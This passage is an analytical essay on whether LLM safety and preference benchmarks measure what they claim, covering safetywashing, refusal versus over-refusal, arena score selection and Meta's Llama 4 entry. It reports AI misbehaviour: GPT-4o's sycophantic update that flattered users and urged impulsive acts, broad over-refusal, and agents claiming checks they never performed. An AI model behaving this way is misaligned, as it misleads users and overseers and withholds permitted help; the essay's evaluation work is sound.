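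Safety labels have the opposite problem, because benchmarks that share one often rank models differently. Model rankings from benchmarks with the same safety label correlated 0.29 less, on average, than rankings from benchmarks with the same capability label. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were near or below zero, so a model can look good or bad on "bias" depending on which benchmark its developer picks. Most of the 53 models are openly available, and many are small. The gap between capability and safety labels was larger among newer models, at 0.21 for those released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones.

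Scores on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.42. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. If a developer reports only refusals of harmful requests, making the model refuse more of everything will look like progress.

The gain of 0.062 for this pairing was the largest for any two labels, but it doesn't establish two independent qualities. In the single-trait version, a higher θ always means more right answers, so the formula can't represent a trait, such as general caution, that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other. The judge that scored the replies could also have created some of the negative correlation. If it misclassified a model's hedged answers as refusals, that model would score higher on refusal and lower on over-refusal. But when Desai and colleagues rescored four of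 the benchmarks with a different judge, the correlation became slightly stronger, at −0.48.

### Benchmarks that share a method

Some bias benchmarks score race and gender separately, which allows a small version of Campbell and Fiske's grid. If the scores reflect gender bias and racial bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Instead, the correlation was 0.72 higher for scores from the same benchmark. Format probably doesn't explain all of this method effect, because each benchmark also defines bias in its own way.

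The researchers used regression to predict the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the pair shared a label and whether it shared a scoring format. A higher coefficient means that sharing that feature goes with a higher correlation when the other feature is held constant.

| How the formats are grouped | Shared format | Shared label |
|---|---|---|
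| Multiple choice, exact match, or model judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Model judge, or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With the simpler grouping, scoring by a model judge predicted similarity between benchmarks, but a shared label didn't. Desai and colleagues conclude that a shared judge matters more than a shared concept, but this comparison can hardly separate the two effects, because all its judge-scored benchmarks are about refusal and all but one of its refusal benchmarks are judge-scored. The comparison also leaves out the over-refusal benchmarks, which model judges score too. Models that rank high on those tend to rank lower on the refusal benchmarks, so sharing a judge doesn't guarantee agreement.

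The one exception is a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, in which models choose between two options instead of replying to a harmful request. Its ranking correlated at 0.50 with a benchmark of law-school admission questions and at 0.51 with one of artificial reasoning puzzles, and it grouped with other multiple-choice tests. The shared format may be the reason, but recognising a safe reply is also a different skill from giving one. The item-level test showed gains of 0.030 and 0.035 for the same two pairings, which supports the idea that this version measures something separate. To isolate the effect of format, researchers could give models the same harmful requests in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and have a judge score some of the reasoning answers.

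### When a benchmark fits another label better

Desai and colleagues also tested whether particular benchmarks belonged under a different label. Their statistic is

average |ρ| with benchmarks of the proposed label − average |ρ| with the others of the current label

where |ρ| is the size of a rank correlation, ignoring its sign. Suppose that a benchmark labelled "bias" correlates at 0.30, −0.10 and 0.20 with three other bias benchmarks, and at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 with three reasoning benchmarks. The averages are 0.20 and 0.40, so the statistic is 0.20, which favours relabelling it "reasoning". A negative result would favour the current label.

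BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. For accuracy on BBQ, the statistic was 0.15 in favour of reasoning, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23.

Part of that 0.15 may arise because bias benchmarks agree so little with one another, since a benchmark in an incoherent group will tend to look closer to almost any coherent group than to its own. Because reasoning and knowledge were indistinguishable in these data, "reasoning" may also mean general ability here. Either way, better accuracy on BBQ is poor evidence of less bias. Yet BBQ was the only bias benchmark OpenAI used when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the only one Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in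 February 2026.

Another case is a fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection, in which models guess from a list of attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They lose marks if their guesses differ by race or gender. A model that knows more about historical inequality may show larger differences. The test correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias (0.14, interval 0.05 to 0.24), but the correlation with knowledge was negative. As a check on the method, the researchers also tried relabeling OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, as each of three capabilities. All three results were clearly negative, from −0.62 to −0.52.

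### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything that wouldn't improve with general progress anyway. They defined safetywashing as presenting ordinary capability gains as safety gains. To measure capability, they took 26 chatbots' scores on 12 benchmarks and found the weighted total that captured the most variation among the models, about 71%. They then correlated that total with each safety score, arranged so that higher always meant safer.

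| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgements) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (chat answers graded by a model judge) | 0.79 |
| BBQ, when the passage supplies the answer | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 0.62 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| BBQ, when the passage leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
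| Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons) | −0.88 |

The paper found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks mostly followed capability. It calls this a jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things differ because they have different names.

The table includes Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench because Ren and colleagues counted them as the usual measures of alignment with human preferences. General ability, as well as fidelity, appeal and safety, might therefore raise preference scores. But a correlation of 0.62 means that capability accounts for only about 38% of the variation in arena ranks. Appeal and noise could each account for some of the rest.

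A safety score can correlate with capability and still be accurate, since more capable models may really believe fewer myths. Ren and colleagues accept that such a score might capture a real safety property, but argue that if the score improves with capability anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. That is sensible advice about priorities, but it doesn't establish what the score measures.

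Sometimes a metric's own formula mixes capability with the property it is meant to measure. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. It equals the squared calibration error plus a second term that shrinks as the model gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose one model always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Another model always states 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but it gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.10. Across chatbots, Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

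The newer data mostly support them. Desai and colleagues found that a single trait predicted answers to a pair of benchmarks about as well when one measured ethics and the other capability as when both measured capability. This was nearly true of unsafe-behaviour benchmarks too, once the researchers reversed the scores to account for safety falling as capability rises. That group includes WMDP, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions. WMDP counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and therefore as safe, so its score can't distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that withholds it.

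The BBQ accuracy that Desai and colleagues relabelled is an average over questions with and without an answer in the passage. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the two kinds related to capability in opposite directions. BBQ's creators included the answerable questions mainly for comparison, and those questions may be why the average correlates with reasoning.

Ren and colleagues recommended designing safety benchmarks that don't correlate with capability. That isn't enough, because random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either. A benchmark can also be unrelated to others that supposedly measure the same quality, as the weak agreement within safety labels shows.

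### When two tests of validity disagree

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove general ability from their comparisons between labels, so reasoning and knowledge could be separate abilities that rise together in better models. They suggest subtracting the main dimension of model performance from every benchmark and correlating what is left.

Zhu (2026) tried something similar in *One Capability or Many?*, using release date in place of general ability. Zhu wanted to know whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps, measure anything that ordinary tests don't. The data came from 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 of the study's benchmarks on a public leaderboard in July 2026.

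The first test used factor analysis, the technique that Feuer and colleagues applied to one judge's criteria, and kept only factors that explained more variation than random data would. Each of the 12 benchmarks contributed 1 unit of variation. The first factor explained 9.53 units, above its threshold of 1.79, while the second explained 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. One factor also remained after Zhu subtracted what release date could predict, so the economic benchmarks had no separate factor.

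In the other test, Zhu predicted each economic score from the remaining 11 benchmarks, using either their plain average or a three-factor summary. The three factors did better, lowering the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) and raising the share of variation explained from 77% to 81%. If the benchmarks shared only a single general ability, the extra factors shouldn't have helped.

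The tests can disagree because, with 96 configurations, a second factor has to be fairly large to stand out from random data, while a small but consistent improvement in prediction is easier to detect. But the predictive result has weaknesses. No rule for choosing the number of factors selected three, and the advantage reversed when Zhu used decision-tree prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. The three factors also helped to predict the eight ordinary benchmarks. So the scores contain more than one dimension, but nothing shows that any dimension is specific to the economic benchmarks.

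This makes the finding about reasoning and knowledge somewhat stronger, because it is supported by both rank correlations and predictions of held-back answers. The two methods can still conflict for individual pairs of benchmarks. CALM, a bias benchmark, correlated at 0.57 with a reasoning benchmark that involves matching database records, yet treating the two as separate traits improved prediction by 0.063, about as much as for refusal and over-refusal. In a study of a dozen image models, a structural test would have even less chance of finding separate factors for fidelity and appeal, so failing to find them would be only weak evidence against them.

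### Concepts made of parts

Weak agreement among safety benchmarks isn't necessarily a fault, because safety may be a composite defined by its parts rather than a single trait that produces all the scores. Two thermometers in the same room should agree because the same temperature causes both readings, and if they don't, at least one is wrong. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, is a composite. It adds up marks for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, which needn't rise and fall together. Dropping one because it correlated poorly with the others would leave out something doctors need to know.

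Desai and colleagues use the Apgar score to explain why their tests may not suit every concept. Safety, like the Apgar score, is plausibly a composite. A model can be careful with private data but careless about weapons, and both matter to safety. Even refusal may have parts, since a model could refuse plain requests for malware but comply with a disguised one. Low correlations among such parts aren't evidence that any of them is a bad measure. But they do mean that no one part can measure safety as a whole, so a developer who reports one safety benchmark has said little about the others.

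Researchers could use the same argument to excuse almost any failed test if they can call a concept composite after seeing the correlations. To prevent this, a benchmark's creators could name the concept's parts in advance, and scores on two benchmarks of the same part should then correlate.

An overall preference vote also resembles a composite of fidelity, appeal, safety and other qualities, and it can be useful even if those qualities don't correlate. But a doctor who sees a low Apgar score can look up which sign was poor, and every sign counts equally. A vote total doesn't show how voters rated each quality or how much weight they gave it.

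Few benchmark papers address such questions. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. In 61.2% of cases, the creators had defined what they were measuring as a composite, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of such concepts separately. About a fifth of the papers gave no definition. Of the definitions in the rest, 47.8% were contested, including that of "harmlessness".

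Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly loose arguments as evidence, such as a claim that the design captured users' intentions better. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with a similar benchmark, the minimum for checking convergent validity. Just 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. On the 46 papers that two reviewers read, their chance-corrected agreement was only moderate (0.52), so the percentages are approximate.

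### The missing study of image benchmarks

No comparable study of image preference benchmarks appears to exist. The rank correlations between three checklist benchmarks and an arena, for 11 image systems, cover only a small part of the correlation matrix, and other work covers different parts.

*What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024) compared four automatic scores for instruction fidelity. The three that rely on questions about the image correlated moderately to strongly with one another but only weakly with CLIPScore, which compares the image and the text directly. Ross and colleagues suspect that the three scores agree partly because their methods are similar. Their setup probably increased the agreement, because the same language model wrote the questions for all three scores and the same vision model answered nearly all of them. The study didn't include a measure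 of appeal, so it can't test discriminant validity.

In *Trade-offs in Image Generation*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) scored 14 models on ten different qualities, including aesthetics, content, toxicity and bias, using prompts that each tested a particular pair. But the same vision-language model gave all the scores, so a correlation between aesthetics and content could come from the images or from the way that model scores them.

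A study with the full matrix would also need image models that aren't simply better or worse at everything. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) may include some. Its 801 prompts set conditions that are hard to meet exactly, such as a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, met every condition on 23.9% of the prompts that the software could score. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote a program to draw each picture, did so on 40.5%, but its pictures were less attractive, according to a model judge. Including systems like this would make it easier to see whether a benchmark correlates with fidelity or appeal, because models with higher fidelity would no longer always have higher appeal.

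## Two releases in April 2025 and the preference scores behind them

Companies use preference scores to decide whether a new model is ready and to advertise it afterwards. Both uses went wrong in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, partly because test users liked the new version, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, with an arena score from a different version.

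### An update that users liked

OpenAI began rolling out its update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night they changed its standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The company's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged it.

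OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model uses memory and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

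An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. A user describes a weak business plan and asks for an opinion. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply wins when

0.4w > 0.2(1 − w)

or when w is above one third. Three changes that each move 0.15 of the weight to approval would leave the honest reply ahead if made singly. Made together, they raise w to 0.45, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI didn't publish its actual weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

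Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. The company also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Those users seemed to like it. But some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model based on the evaluation and A/B test results, and later called this "the wrong call".

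Users probably did like the new version when they tried it, as the A/B tests indicated, though OpenAI gave no figures. The company also took this result as evidence that the update would be good for them. Someone told that a weak plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up immediately and lose money on the plan months later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Feedback also helped expose the problem. Staff watched users' reactions over the weekend, and the company thanked people who had spoken up. Unlike a thumbs-down, a written complaint can explain what is wrong with a reply.

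A separate honesty test would have had to check whether the model's assessments depended on what the user hoped to hear. Researchers could give the old and new versions the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. An honest model might phrase its criticism more gently for the plan's owner, but it should find the same faults. The test would need some sound plans too, because otherwise a model that criticised everything would pass. A checklist of instruction fidelity would have caught less of the problem, because flattering a user who asks for encouragement is, in a sense, following their instructions.

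OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to try models earlier. It also committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception, unreliability or problems with personality, even when A/B tests look good. The last change matters most, because the company released the model in April despite a warning. But testers' unease can be mistaken too, and a company that stopped every update that felt slightly off would hold back many good ones. Turning the unease into a specific test, such as the one with the two plans, would help show which warnings are justified.

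### An arena score for another model

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), it claimed that the model had the best ratio of performance to cost in its class, and cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, the site that ran Chatbot Arena. The same sentence attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported the rankings over the next week. The experimental version ranked second. Under style control, the arena's correction for length and formatting, it ranked fifth with 1307 points. The released version entered the list in 32nd place.

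These figures somewhat overstate the difference. Style control shifts other models' scores too, so the fall from 1417 to 1307 doesn't measure how much style added to Maverick's score. The drop of 30 places may also reflect a modest difference in points, because many models had nearly equal scores. Style control moved the experimental version down only three places, so length and formatting, at least as it measures them, don't seem to explain most of the gap between the two versions.

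The arena's operator responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with prompts, answers and votes. That version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator added that Meta's reading of the arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that it was updating the policy.

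According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. The article notes in Meta's defence that the arena had not specifically forbidden customised models, and that the entry's name included "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality people saw to services that hadn't finished setting up the models. Setup problems may have hurt the released version in some places, but they don't explain why Meta cited a score from another version.

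The score of 1417 was good evidence that arena visitors preferred the experimental version's answers to those of most rivals, but Meta used it to support a claim about the performance of a model those visitors hadn't judged. Even if the two versions had been identical, the votes would have measured what visitors liked in a chat, which is only part of performance. Maverick scored 49 on Artificial Analysis's index of standard tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek V3, which scored 53. It correctly answered 28.1% of questions about stories of 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its 32nd place in the arena would have been a poor guide to either result.

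To find out what the chat tuning had improved, researchers could have given both versions the same prompts and checked which instructions each answer followed and which facts it got right. If the two versions had done equally well, the experimental version's lead among voters would have come mostly from appeal. If the experimental version had followed more instructions, the tuning would have improved instruction fidelity too. Only the released version's results could support a claim about the model people could download.

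### Choosing the best of many entries

Meta had tested many other versions in the arena before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million contests and counted 27 private Meta models in March 2025, or 43 including the arena's leaderboard for models that take images. Google had 10 private models between January and March. A company could test several versions under code names and publish only the best one's score. The paper discloses that some of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

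Publishing only the best score inflates it even if every version is equally good. The highest of N measured scores is likely to have a positive random error:

expected highest score = true score + c × standard error

For normally distributed errors, c is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. An arena score with a margin of error of ±20 points has a standard error of about 10, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high.

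As a test, Singh and colleagues entered one Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The operator, now called Arena, objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit such noise by publishing only the higher score.

How much companies gain this way is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated versions whose scores varied around an average of 1200. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. By the formula above, those gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so they can't both come from the same simulation. Arena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points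 after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which implies a standard error of about 5 points.

Arena also argued that the gain disappears as new votes come in. If a score is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 unbiased votes reduce the error to about 7 points. But new votes correct only errors due to luck. If one of 27 versions wins because voters like its emoticons, later voters will probably like them too, and its score will stay high. Arena considers it useful for companies to find their best models this way. That is true if "best" means most popular with arena voters, but the company may pass over a version that follows instructions better.

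Companies can also train on the prompts that arena visitors send. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of arena data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that Arena-Hard relies on a model judge, not human voters. So the experiment doesn't measure how much a model would gain in the arena itself. Like Feuer and colleagues' training experiments, though, it shows that an Arena-Hard score can double without comparable improvement elsewhere.

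The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues described private testing as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies, and found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena said that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January. Even if private testing is open to every developer, it can still mainly benefit companies with dozens of versions to test.

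### What the arena reports in 2026

The arena's current rules would exclude an entry like Meta's. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026, limits the leaderboard to publicly available models. A developer can get a score published up to two weeks before a model's release, but must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the entry until it has tested the released model. Since September 2025, Arena has labeled scores from anonymous testing "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release.

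Arena's 2026 policy still allows private testing. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of versions a developer could test at once, perhaps at three, but the policy does neither. Developers may test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any version before its test is complete. Readers therefore can't tell from a model's score how many other versions its developer tried. The rules also cover only what Arena lists, not how a company describes the result in its own announcement.

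Arena has added other measures alongside its votes and has had to revise some of them. Its steerability measure for AI agents originally recorded whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. An agent that made no mistakes earned no credit, so Arena changed the formula in September 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In October, it introduced an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models over 90,000 agent sessions. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists the three failures the index measures: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena found, for example, that agents claimed to have performed checks that they hadn't. "Alignment" here has little to do with whether people like an answer. But Arena has also extended its use of preferences. In July, it launched a service that ranks models using reward models built on its votes.

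The addition closest to an honesty measure is a factuality score, also from July 2026. Software extracts checkable claims from both answers in a contest, and search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Arena then fits the models' ratings to the votes and the factuality results together, minimising

(1 − w) × error on votes + w × error on factuality

plus a small technical penalty. The default w is 0.25, but visitors see this ranking only if they switch it on.

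Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference and factuality scores, and called the two "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. Because the votes and the fact checks concern the same contests, this is useful evidence that the two scores measure different things. Some of the weakness in the correlation could come from errors by the search agents or from a narrow range of accuracy among the models. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as w increased. This could happen even if pleasing voters doesn't make a model less accurate, because when two measures are only weakly related, the leaders on one will usually be closer to average on the other.

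The factuality score would probably have missed much of GPT-4o's flattery because it excludes opinions such as "your plan is brilliant". An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one. If neither answer contains any checkable claims, the comparison isn't counted towards the score. A reply that only praises the user's plan therefore can't lose on this measure.
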